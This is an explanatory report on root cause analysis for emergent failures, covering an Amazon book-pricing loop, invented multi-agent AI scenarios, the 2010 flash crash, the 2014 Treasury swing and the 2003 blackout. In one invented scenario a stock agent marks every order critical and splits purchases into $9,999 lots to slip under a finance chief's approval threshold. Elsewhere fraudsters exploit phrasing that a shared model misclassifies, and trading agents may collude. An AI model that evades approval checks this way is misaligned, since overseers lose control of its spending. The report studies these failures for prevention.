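# Root cause analysis for failures that emerge from many interacting AI systems

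## What makes a failure emergent, and what counts as its cause?

Root cause analysis traces a harmful event back to the factors that produced it, so that people can change them and prevent a repeat. The search usually ends at a broken part or a person's mistake, but an emergent failure may involve neither. An emergent failure is a harmful outcome that arises from interactions among the parts of a system and that nobody would discover by inspecting any one part alone. Such failures matter more now that companies have begun to deploy AI agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and acting on their surroundings. A set of agents that affect one another is a multi-agent system, whether or not one organisation runs them all. Emergent failures are older than AI agents, though, and one of the clearest cases involved only two very simple programs.

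In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon offered new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook from 1992 that had gone out of print. The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how a member of his laboratory went to buy a copy and found the cheaper of the two listed at $1,730,045.91. Eisen reloaded the page over the following days and worked out what was going on. Once a day the seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. One full round therefore multiplied both prices by

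0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

and after n rounds a starting price P had become P × 1.268ⁿ. Since the multiplier is greater than 1, that quantity grows without limit. To get from $100 to the eventual peak of $23,698,655.93 takes ln(236,987) ÷ ln(1.2684), or about 52 rounds, which at one round a day is seven and a half weeks. The arithmetic fits what Eisen saw. On the second day of watching, the dearer copy cost $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds from there give a figure within $50 of the peak.

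Neither program malfunctioned. Eisen supposes that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. His preferred explanation for bordeebook is that it had no copy, counted on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and added a margin to cover the cost of buying the book elsewhere. Against a rival with a fixed price of $100, profnath's program would have set a price of $99.83 and bordeebook's $127.06, and the prices would have stayed there. The growth came from the two rules together. Changing either rule would have stopped it, provided the change was big enough to bring the product of the two price multipliers down to 1. Bordeebook would have had to cut its margin from 27% to about 0.17%, or profnath to undercut by 21% instead of 0.17%. A maximum price in either program would also have stopped the growth.

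### What counts as a cause

Several things in this story could be called "the cause", so it helps to have separate words for them. The trigger is the event that sets off a failure at a particular moment. If Eisen's guess about bordeebook is right, the trigger was bordeebook's listing of a book it did not own. A contributing condition is a standing feature of the system without which the trigger would have done little or no harm. Two contributing conditions here were that neither program had an upper limit and that nobody at either shop looked at the price for weeks.

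A root cause is a factor deep enough in the causal history that changing it would prevent similar failures, and a failure may have several. How deep it must be depends on which failures count as similar. A smaller margin at bordeebook would have ended this spiral, but any other pair of sellers could still have started their own, and Eisen thought it impossible that he had stumbled on the only example. A price check run by Amazon would have covered every pair. The choice of a root cause therefore depends partly on which future failures one wants to prevent and who is in a position to prevent them.

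Claims of this sort rest on counterfactuals, statements of what would have happened had one thing been different. Had profnath priced at 75% of its rival, the product of the two sellers' multipliers would have been 0.953 and both prices would have fallen, which is a different failure. Simple arithmetic is enough to work this out because Eisen recovered both rules exactly. The end of the episode shows why such counterfactuals are useful. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much, so bordeebook's rule was evidently still running. If profnath's owner had entered a new price but left profnath's rule running too, the book would have been back above $20 million in about seven weeks.

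A common cause is one factor that produces several failures which look separate. Eisen mentions that several companies were selling pricing software to Amazon's retailers. If one of those products had lacked an upper limit on prices, and so a dozen unrelated titles had reached absurd prices in the same month, the missing limit would have been a common cause. A cascade is a sequence in which each failure makes the next more likely. There would have been a cascade if a library's purchasing program had bought the book, the payment had emptied the library's account, and its other orders had then bounced.

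### Four patterns

The booksellers illustrate a feedback loop, in which each system's output comes back to it, altered, as an input. Accounts of the 2010 flash crash in US share prices describe much faster loops. Three other common patterns are cascades, many systems reacting alike, and conflicting instructions from two controllers. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, gives examples of all three with AI agents. Its central claim is that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. The examples are invented, so they show that such failures are plausible but are not evidence of how often they happen.

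In the example of a cascade, a manufacturer runs its supply chain with four agents. The forecasting agent, though otherwise competent, misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". The purchasing agent then places rush orders for 105,000 units' worth of material, the planning agent rearranges the factory and books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states. An ordinary investigation would find the part that failed. But the tenfold error cost millions because the other three agents didn't challenge it, and an investigator who stopped at the misread chart would not have explained why they didn't.

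Systems that share a weakness can all make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues imagine a bank's fraud detection split among five agents, all adapted from the same language model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the model consistently misclassifies, so all five agents pass the transactions, and their agreement looks like strong evidence that nothing is wrong. Reliability engineers know this problem well, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calculates its effect on three backup components, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is 1 in a billion. If just 1% of failures come from a cause that the three share, the chance is 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times higher. Agents can also all be wrong because of what Reid and colleagues call conformity bias, in which one agent makes a confident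 mistake and the others go along with it. To distinguish this from a shared weakness, an investigator has to know whether the agents had seen one another's answers, because the two look identical from outside.

Conflicting instructions come from two controllers with authority over the same thing. In the report's example a retailer has one agent that keeps products in stock and another that keeps cash from sitting in unsold goods. The stock agent raises its orders, so the cash agent delays them. The stock agent marks every order as critical. The cash agent then requires the finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts and swings between shortage and glut, while both agents meet their targets. One could call the order-splitting a fault and forbid it, but the two targets would go on pulling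 in opposite directions. (This is also a feedback loop. The patterns overlap, and a real case may show several at once.)

One of the report's communication failures is an even clearer example of harm caused by parts that each work properly. An agent that manages a power grid tells an agent that writes public announcements that a substation is "stable", meaning fragile but within limits. The second agent announces that power is back and that residents may resume normal use. They do, and the substation fails again, even though each agent used the word correctly by the standards of its own field.

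### Where ordinary root cause analysis looks

The best-known technique is to ask "why" repeatedly, five times by convention. Taiichi Ohno's original example from Toyota, reprinted in Lean Blog's *Even Ohno’s Classic “5 Whys” Example Deserves Another Why* (2026), starts with a machine that stopped because an overload blew its fuse. The overload happened because a bearing was poorly lubricated, and the lubrication was poor because the pump was weak. The pump was weak because its shaft was worn, and the shaft wore out because the pump had no strainer to keep out metal scrap. Each problem in this chain has a single cause, and the last cause is a missing part that someone can install.

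Asking the same questions about the textbook produces answers that repeat. The seller bordeebook charged $23.7 million because profnath charged nearly $18.7 million, and profnath charged that because bordeebook had charged slightly more the day before. The fifth answer is the same as the first, with smaller numbers. Someone who traced the prices back another fifty days would reach an ordinary price for an ordinary book without finding anything wrong along the way.

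Fault trees are more rigorous, since they allow for many causes at once. The analyst writes the undesired event at the top, identifies its immediate, necessary and sufficient causes, then does the same for each of those. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. The analyst can then read off the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. This method works well for common causes and for cascades that begin with a fault.

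Fault tree analysis copes much less well with loops. In its handbook, NASA directs analysts to enter a fault in every box and adds, "Do not mix successes with faults." Where two systems send signals to each other, analysts are told to cut the loop: system A fails either from an internal fault or from a bad signal caused by an internal fault in system B, and the branch stops there. The cut is reasonable, because a tree that followed the loop round would list A as a cause of A. But in the booksellers' case, with "textbook costs over $1 million" at the top, one branch would need an internal fault at bordeebook and the other an internal fault at profnath, and neither had one. NASA does recognise faults that belong to the system rather than to any single component, so an analyst could add a box for "product of the two factors exceeds 1", but only after having already thought of the loop.

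Hardware can fail in this way too. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, use the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as their example. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, they generated spurious signals. The software engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. Both the legs and the software worked. The fault lay in how the two components fit together, and testing either one alone would not have exposed it. One can call the design itself a faulty part, but in a sense that is true of every emergent failure. Dulac and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of a whole system, and that a valve may be safe in one plant and dangerous in another. STAMP, Nancy Leveson's model of accidents as failures of control, is based on that idea.

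### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that accidents are inevitable in some systems. He developed this theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* explains it using two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that are unplanned or hard to follow. It is tightly coupled if it has little slack, so that trouble in one part quickly reaches the others. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow believed that small failures there would sooner or later combine in a way that defeats every safeguard. At Three Mile Island, four failures combined. Three of them had happened before,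 the fourth was in a new safety device, and the operators could easily have dealt with any one by itself. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half the core melted.

Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, but he accepted that they are rare. Their rarity makes the theory hard to test, since a long run without an accident is little evidence against it. The theory also covers fewer accidents than people often suppose. Perrow himself excluded Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes.

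Researchers who study what they call high-reliability organisations replied that some organisations do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as US air traffic control and aircraft carriers in peacetime. They credit this record to a shared commitment to safety, constant training, learning from near misses and plenty of backup. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may call off a landing.

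Dulac and colleagues reject both positions. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers removed the coupling, by dividing the sky into sectors with few, controlled handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. High-reliability researchers also describe the organisations they study as knowing almost everything technical about what they do. Such cases can hardly refute Perrow's claim, which is about systems that are tightly coupled and poorly understood. Perrow considered only one remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity, but engineers can also remove hazards, simplify the system, and build in delay.

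That criticism seems right, and it applies to AI agents. Nobody knows a language model's workings as thoroughly as a carrier's crew knows its ship, and Reid and colleagues advise treating these models as black boxes. The high-reliability approach therefore lacks its main requirement. Loosening the coupling is still possible. The booksellers' programs responded to each other only once a day, which gave people seven weeks to notice. Their case also falls outside Perrow's theory in one respect, because the theory starts from small failures that combine, and this case had none.

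### Two difficulties for the investigator

Analysts may never think of the right explanation. According to NASA, a fault tree includes only the faults that the analyst considers realistic, and the designers of Three Mile Island had not conceived that pockets of steam would send misleading information. *Accidents, Normal* describes a subtler problem. Investigators find conditions A and B at the scene and blame them without checking the plants that had A and B but no accident, so they never learn that the accident also needed some condition C. In 2011, many Amazon sellers used pricing software and did not ask millions for a textbook, so the use of pricing software does not explain why the sellers in that case did.

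The other difficulty is that the evidence may be divided among several parties. Each bookseller knew only its own pricing rule. Eisen could reconstruct both rules only because Amazon displayed the prices publicly and there were just two sellers; he remarks that a case with more sellers might have been harder to work out. The bookseller Dan Gregory (2011), in *The Genetics of Book Price Design*, dates Eisen's post to 22 April, four days after the peak, so the whole inquiry took about two weeks. Even so, Eisen could only guess why bordeebook marked the book up by 27%, since that information was in the company's own files. An outsider has far less evidence to work with when agents exchange private messages. Reid and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their guidance to a single organisation that controls how every agent is set up. They leave for future work agents that belong to business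 partners or to competitors, such as the two booksellers.

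## How did the explanation of the 2010 flash crash change?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. More than 15,000 accounts traded that day in just one of the markets involved, whereas the case that Michael Eisen explained in about two weeks involved two pricing programs. Government investigators published an explanation of the crash within five months. Economists soon disputed parts of it, and in 2015 prosecutors charged a trader whom the official account had not mentioned.

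The crash began in the futures market. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a later date at a price agreed now. The E-mini, the contract at the centre of the crash, follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and each contract was then worth about $55,000. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market, or to insure against a fall, without trading the shares of 500 companies separately. The exchange keeps an order book, which lists the prices and quantities at which people are willing to buy and sell. A market is liquid if someone can trade a large amount quickly without moving the price much, which requires plenty of orders near the current price. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade thousands of times a day and try never to hold much of any asset. They supply much of the liquidity, but no rule in the E-mini market requires them to.

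### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Prices had been falling since the morning because of the debt crisis in Europe, and order books were thinning. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company, which the press soon identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to insure against losses on the shares it held. This account comes from the staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reprints much of it.

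Each minute the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that everyone had traded in the minute before, whatever the price and however little time it took. The rule looks cautious, since it slows the sale when the market is quiet. But a busy market doesn't always contain many buyers. Suppose that fast traders pass each contract around among themselves, so that every contract the program sells leads to m trades before somebody keeps it. If V₀ is the volume that would have occurred anyway, the volume in minute t is

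V(t) = V₀ + 0.09 × m × V(t − 1)

which settles at V₀ ÷ (1 − 0.09m). With m = 5 it settles at 1.8 times V₀, and the program sells 16% of the ordinary volume each minute instead of 9%. With m above 11 it never settles, and the result is the booksellers' loop again, with quantities in place of prices. The real market was messier than this, but the regulators' staff did conclude that the program sold faster as volume rose, although the market had not yet absorbed what it had already sold.

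The fast firms were among the first buyers, and they soon wanted to sell. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010), an earlier version of the same study, describes a "hot potato" effect, in which these firms bought contracts from one another and sold them on again. According to the regulators' final report, fast traders took part in trades of more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, but ended up with only about 200 more than before. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between equivalent assets, also bought futures. They hedged by selling the matching shares, or SPY, a fund that holds the whole index, which spread the selling from futures to shares.

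Between 2:32 and 2:45:27 the E-mini fell from 1,127.75 points to 1,070. More selling in that second took it to 1,062, and within another second it was at 1,056. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, less than 1% of the quantity at the start of the day. The next trade would have broken a limit of six points, so at 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped all trades for five seconds, though people could still place and cancel orders. Trading resumed at 1,056.75. Five seconds later the price began to climb, and it reached 1,123.75 by 3:06.

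The pause is the closest thing to an experiment in this episode. Waddell & Reed's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then and had 40,000 left. Judging from the times in the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), it sold the rest by about 2:51, so more than half of the sale took place while the price was rising. The sale alone therefore can't have determined the price's direction. The supply of willing buyers mattered at least as much, though a price that low might have attracted them without any pause.

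Individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Many of the firms that normally quote prices had withdrawn, leaving only stub quotes. These are offers to trade at absurd prices, such as one cent, which firms post to satisfy a rule that they must always quote something. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which become orders to sell at any price once a share drops to a chosen level. These orders pushed prices down further, and some were filled at the stub quotes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

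### What the investigators could find out, and when

The preliminary report, published on 18 May, twelve days after the crash, set out six working hypotheses, including a link between falling futures and falling shares and the effects of stop-loss orders and stub quotes. Another concerned a safety measure at the New York Stock Exchange, which slows trading in a share when its price moves too fast. Some people suspected that this had sent orders to other exchanges with fewer buyers, while others thought it had helped. The staff had found no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism, but they could not rule these out. They also described one trader that had only sold and had accounted for 9% of the volume while it was active. The law forbade them to identify it.

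Suspicion had fallen on this trader early. NBC5 reported in May on an internal document from the exchange's owner, CME Group, according to which officials had "quickly focused" on Waddell & Reed's sale because it "superficially appeared to be anomalous activity". FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes a statement in which Waddell & Reed replied that it had made only 1% of the day's trades and that the market normally absorbs sales of that size easily. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day and 9% of those traded in the 19 minutes of the sale.

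The final report's comparison with an earlier sale is more informative than either percentage. In the previous twelve months, only two sellers had sold as many E-minis in one day, and one of them was the same company. In that earlier sale, it entered some orders by hand and used programs that took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it sold as many in about 20 minutes. The comparison shows that size alone does not produce a crash. It doesn't separate the effect of the sale's speed from that of market conditions, because there is no fast sale on a calm day for comparison.

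The final report is dated 30 September 2010, almost five months after the crash, and the most likely reason for the wait is the state of the records. Futures trades were easy to trace because every E-mini trade takes place on one exchange, which gives the CFTC a record of the accounts on both sides, but shares traded in many places at once. According to the SEC's own description in Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), by 18 May it had collected data on over 19 billion traded shares, along with the best prices quoted on every exchange for 7,800 securities in each millisecond of the day. The staff wrote that trading took microseconds, while the collection of data about it was "neither standardized nor fully automated". They had to check all the data before they could use it, and no single database showed who had placed which order across all the exchanges (the SEC later ordered the industry to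 build one, the Consolidated Audit Trail). Schapiro and Gensler (2010) also mention interviews with market participants in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*.

Readers of the final report disagreed about what it had found. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* presented the report as tracing the crash to a single trade. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit" and listed the nervous market, the lack of buyers and the links between exchanges. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the trade journal had identified the trigger and Chilton was listing contributing conditions.

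### Fast traders

Many people blamed high-frequency trading. In a June 2010 survey, over 80% of US financial advisers thought that "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" was the main cause. The best evidence on the role of high-frequency trading comes from a study by Kirilenko and colleagues, who worked for the CFTC at the time and could see every account's trades. The regulators' staff based part of their report on a draft of the study.

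E-mini traders have no official labels, so Kirilenko and colleagues sorted the accounts by behaviour. An account counted as an intermediary if, on the three days before the crash, it bought and sold steadily but never built up a large position relative to its trading. They called the 16 busiest of these accounts high-frequency traders. On 6 May these 16 did almost a third of all E-mini trading but rarely held more than 3,000 contracts. During the 13 minutes of the fall, investors who were mainly selling that day sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while those who were mainly buying took only about 50,000. The high-frequency traders couldn't have absorbed the remaining 30,000 without abandoning their normal way of trading. Most of those contracts went to a group that included the arbitrageurs.

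Kirilenko and colleagues then measured how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second, on the three earlier days, and tested whether the relationship changed during the crash. It changed for the slower intermediaries but not for the 16 fast traders. In this respect the crash was an emergent failure, because an inspector who had studied the fast traders' programs on 5 May would have seen essentially the same behaviour that accompanied the crash on 6 May, and would have had no reason to object to it.

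It is harder to establish whether the fast traders made the crash worse. In the 2010 version, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these firms had not triggered the crash but had added to the volatility. Just before the pause, the firms sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, as the price dropped sharply. The published version is more cautious. Its summary keeps only the finding about unchanged behaviour, and the text notes that holdings and prices influence each other, so the statistical link between them doesn't show which was the cause.

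### Toxic orders

Another explanation starts hours before the big sale. Firms that quote prices lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do, and economists call a flow of such orders toxic. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, argued that toxic orders had built up over hours and days until the firms that supplied liquidity left, and that the crash might not have happened if they had stayed. Nobody can observe what traders know, so the three economists used lopsided trading as a sign of it. Their measure, VPIN, divides trading into buckets that each contain the same volume V. It splits each bucket into trades that buyers initiated, B, and trades that sellers initiated, S, and averages the imbalance over the last n buckets:

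VPIN = (1/n) × Σ |B − S| ÷ V

The result ranges from 0, when buying and selling are perfectly balanced, to 1, when all trading is in one direction. In a later article, the three wrote that VPIN had reached its highest level in the E-mini's history by 2:30 p.m. on 6 May, two minutes before the crash began. If that is correct, regulators would have had a warning signal.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, checked this against every E-mini trade from January 2008 to July 2010. VPIN did rise on 6 May, from below 0.40 in early trading to about 0.53 just before the crash. But it had exceeded 0.53 on 26 earlier days, about once a month, so an alarm set at that level would have been false on each of those days. VPIN reached its record only after the crash was over.

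Andersen and Bondarenko also found a flaw in how VPIN was calculated. The original method counted all the trading in a minute as buying if the price had risen and as selling if it had fallen, then measured the imbalance within "buckets" of equal trading volume. On a quiet day a bucket may take ten minutes to fill, and the buying and selling minutes mostly cancel out. In frantic trading it can fill in a minute or two. If coin tosses decided which minutes counted as buying, a bucket made of ten equal minutes would show an average imbalance of 25%, a bucket of two minutes 50%, and a bucket of one minute 100%. VPIN therefore rises whenever trading speeds up, even if no trader has private information. When Andersen and Bondarenko classified trades in blocks of equal volume instead of minutes, high readings went with lower volatility.

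Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, proposed a new way of separating purchases from sales and maintained that VPIN was a useful indicator. Andersen and Bondarenko tested that version too and found similar results, with VPIN at least as high on 49 earlier days as it was before the crash. In a rejoinder, also called *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) objected that their critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate". That objection does little to undermine the count of 26 days, because Andersen and Bondarenko followed the three's published algorithm to produce it. Quoting firms did withdraw on 6 May, but VPIN is weak evidence that toxic orders made them withdraw.

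### Broken links between markets

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the role of arbitrageurs. When a large seller pushes down the price in one market, arbitrageurs normally buy there and sell in another, which connects the seller to buyers everywhere. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller meets only local buyers, and the price can drop suddenly (Menkveld, 2017, *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*). Menkveld and Yueshen found that prices for the same thing in different markets drifted unusually far apart seconds before the crash, both for the E-mini and SPY and for the 31 shares in the index that crashed worst. The shares whose prices diverged earliest also crashed earliest, according to Yueshen's account in INSEAD Knowledge, *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*.

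At the widest point, traders could buy E-minis for over 1% less than the price of SPY, and the gap persisted. Using the large seller's trades, Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the seller, initially the chief suspect, itself lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the value of the sale, by selling while the E-mini market was disconnected from SPY.

Chilton had concluded that the links between markets made the crash worse. Menkveld and Yueshen blame the loss of those links, which points to a different remedy. Both may be right about different minutes of the crash, since arbitrage carried the selling into shares while it still worked, and its later failure left the E-mini with few buyers. But the order of events doesn't prove Menkveld and Yueshen's explanation. Violent price movements make arbitrage risky, so the same turmoil could have both driven the arbitrageurs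 away and brought prices down. Menkveld and Yueshen call their own evidence "suggestive" in their published paper, *The Flash Crash*.

### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors and the CFTC accused him of spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. According to the CFTC's complaint, Sarao used a program that kept four to six very large sell orders in the book, a few price steps above the best offer. The program moved the orders whenever the price moved, so they stayed visible but were rarely filled. Other programs that read the order book would have treated them as a sign of heavy selling to come.

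The 2010 investigators had not mentioned Sarao. The study by Kirilenko and colleagues could not have revealed his spoofing, because its data contained only completed trades, not cancelled orders. In *Flash Crash* (2020), the journalist Liam Vaughan describes how an anonymous trader in Chicago noticed the strange orders while going through a recording of that day's order book, and took the evidence to the CFTC as a whistleblower. So the discovery came from an outsider who knew what spoofing looked like and examined a different kind of record. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, helped the authorities, and was sentenced in 2020 to time served and a year of home detention.

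Sarao's orders probably don't explain much of the fall. The CFTC put them at close to $200 million, or about 3,600 contracts, while Waddell & Reed sold 75,000. They did make up at least a fifth of the sell orders in the book, and they had been there for over two hours. But Sarao switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the drop, and had used it on many other days without a similar fall. The CFTC alleged only that the orders had contributed to an imbalance in the book, which was one of the conditions for the crash. In this report's terms, they were a contributing condition, and probably a modest one.

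A better explanation would require knowing how other traders' programs would have responded to a different order book, and firms keep those programs secret. Several years after the arrest, Yueshen listed a large sale, a technical glitch and one fraudulent trader as possible causes, and concluded that the true cause was still not understood.

### The Treasury market in 2014

Investigators had another chance after 15 October 2014, when the market for US government bonds had a flash crash in reverse, with prices jumping and then falling back. Between 9:33 and 9:45 that morning, the yield on ten-year bonds, which falls when their price rises, dropped by 0.16 percentage points and then recovered. No news explained the move. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but they were only slightly worse than expected. Staff from the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed,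 SEC and CFTC spent nine months on the case and published their findings in the *Joint Staff Report* (2015). They had records of trades in both bonds and bond futures that identified each participant.

The staff looked for a large seller or buyer like the one in 2010. Several big trades had taken place before 9:33, none of them unusual in size, and the staff found no sign that any large trade or order directly caused the swing. No group of investors changed its holdings much in those twelve minutes. The high-speed trading firms kept trading, and their share of trading rose. They offered smaller quantities but kept their buying and selling prices close together. Banks that deal in bonds widened the gap between theirs, and for a while they offered almost no bonds for sale. A large number of cancelled orders had slowed the futures exchange's computers just before 9:33, and an unusual number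 of trades had the same firm on both sides, but the staff could not tell whether either fact mattered. They concluded that "no single cause is apparent in the data".

The staff called their data an incomplete snapshot, since related markets lay outside it. More data of the same kind might not have helped, though. The five agencies knew who had made each trade, but unlike Eisen they did not know the rules that the programs followed. (Economists who studied the hedge fund losses of August 2007 had even less and had to guess at the funds' strategies.)

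The 2014 swing in Treasury prices suggests that a thin order book, fast firms protecting themselves, and high volume can cause prices to move suddenly and then reverse without a conspicuous trigger. Similar conditions were present in the 2010 flash crash, along with Waddell & Reed's sale. The sale may therefore explain why the crash came at 2:32 and went so far, but explain less about why a crash was possible at all.

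### AI agents that react alike

In 2026 the Bank of England began to warn of a related danger from AI agents. In April it told a parliamentary committee that it was testing the risks with scenarios and simulations, and would look for "herding", in which agents all do the same thing at once (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). On 30 June Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in the speech *Agents of change* (2026) that agents responding similarly to the same prompt or trigger could amplify volatility when markets are already under stress. In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, added that trading agents might also collude and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

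These are forecasts, and by Breeden's account trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. But existing trading programs have already reacted together to false information. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to announce explosions at the White House, and share prices briefly crashed. Agents built on the same language model could have more in common than those programs did, and the model would then be a common cause of many seemingly separate decisions to sell.

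The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulated markets to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. In a simulation, investigators can run the same day again with one rule changed, which they could never do for 6 May 2010. However, the results are reliable only to the extent that the simulated agents resemble real ones.

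Breeden also raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, saw the speech as a possible change of course, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. The five-second pause of 2010 is an encouraging precedent for a circuit breaker, but it covered only the E-mini, and some of the worst trades in individual shares happened after it.

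## How do investigators reconstruct a blackout?

Known physical laws govern every part of a power grid, whoever owns it, so blackout investigators are better placed than the regulators who examined the market crashes of 2010 and 2014. Those regulators had detailed trade records but did not know the rules that the trading programs followed. The United States and Canada relied on physical laws when they investigated the blackout of 14 August 2003, as did a European panel after Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025.

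### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, some of them for four days. Within a day the US and Canadian governments had set up a joint inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which published its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* in 2004.

FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, relied on software that raised an alarm whenever a line or a power station had a problem. The software stopped working without anyone in the control room noticing. The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The program then stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. Its server failed at 14:41. The stalled program transferred to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages about both failures and restarted the main server at 15:08. Their diagnostics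 listed every process as running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. The alarms were still frozen, and the staff did not check with the control room.

The operators took the absence of alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong. The rest of the software kept collecting correct measurements and sending them to other organisations, so for a time FirstEnergy's neighbours knew more about its lines than its own operators did. At 14:32 AEP, a neighbouring utility, called about a line that had switched itself off and on again, but FirstEnergy had no record of this happening. According to the task force, the operators used their outdated information to discount such warnings. They learned of the alarm failure only at 15:42. They then considered a complete restart but decided against it, because the grid already looked precarious and they would have had even less information during the restart.

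By that time FirstEnergy had lost three of its main high-voltage lines, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. Lines sag as they heat up, and each of these had touched a tree while carrying less current than its rated limit. Overgrown trees were therefore a common cause. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and smaller lines began to fail too. At 16:05:57 a fourth large line, Sammis-Star, disconnected without touching anything. Its relay, an automatic switch that protects equipment, had measured high current and low voltage, which resembles a distant short circuit. Relays in Ohio and Michigan then disconnected other overloaded lines for the same reason, as their settings required. Ohio separated from Pennsylvania at about 16:10:38 and the Northeast from the rest of the eastern grid at 16:10:45. More than 500 generating units shut down, many of them to prevent damage.

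### Putting events in order and testing them

The investigators had to establish the order of more than 800 events, most of which took place in six minutes. They had thousands of entries from many companies' recorders, whose clocks disagreed. The loss of a line registers at both of its ends and changes the voltage and flow at nearby stations, so an investigator can use a record with a reliable clock to correct the times in one without. More than 100 volunteers assisted the industry's own staff, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a companion report from the body that sets reliability standards. The task force published a timeline on 12 September, four weeks after the blackout, and deliberately left out causes and blame.

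Engineers next built a computer model of the grid as it stood at 15:05, just before the first of the three lines failed, and checked its results against actual measurements. They then removed major components from the model one at a time and found that the grid could have survived the loss of any of them. This ruled out several possible causes, including the shutdown of a power station near Cleveland at 13:31 and the day's heavy electricity trade between regions, which had weakened the grid but left it secure. Once the engineers removed the line lost at 15:05, one further failure was enough to push equipment beyond its limits, which showed that the grid had stopped being safe an hour before the blackout.

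Investigators could also use the model to test what would have happened if operators had acted differently. The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star failed, about 2.5% of the 61,800 MW eventually lost, could have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy's operators did not know the state of their grid, so they had no reason to cut demand and did not do it.

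### Voltage and reactive power

The 2003 cascade spread mainly through overloaded lines, while the one in Spain spread through voltage that was too high, which had never before caused a blackout in Europe.

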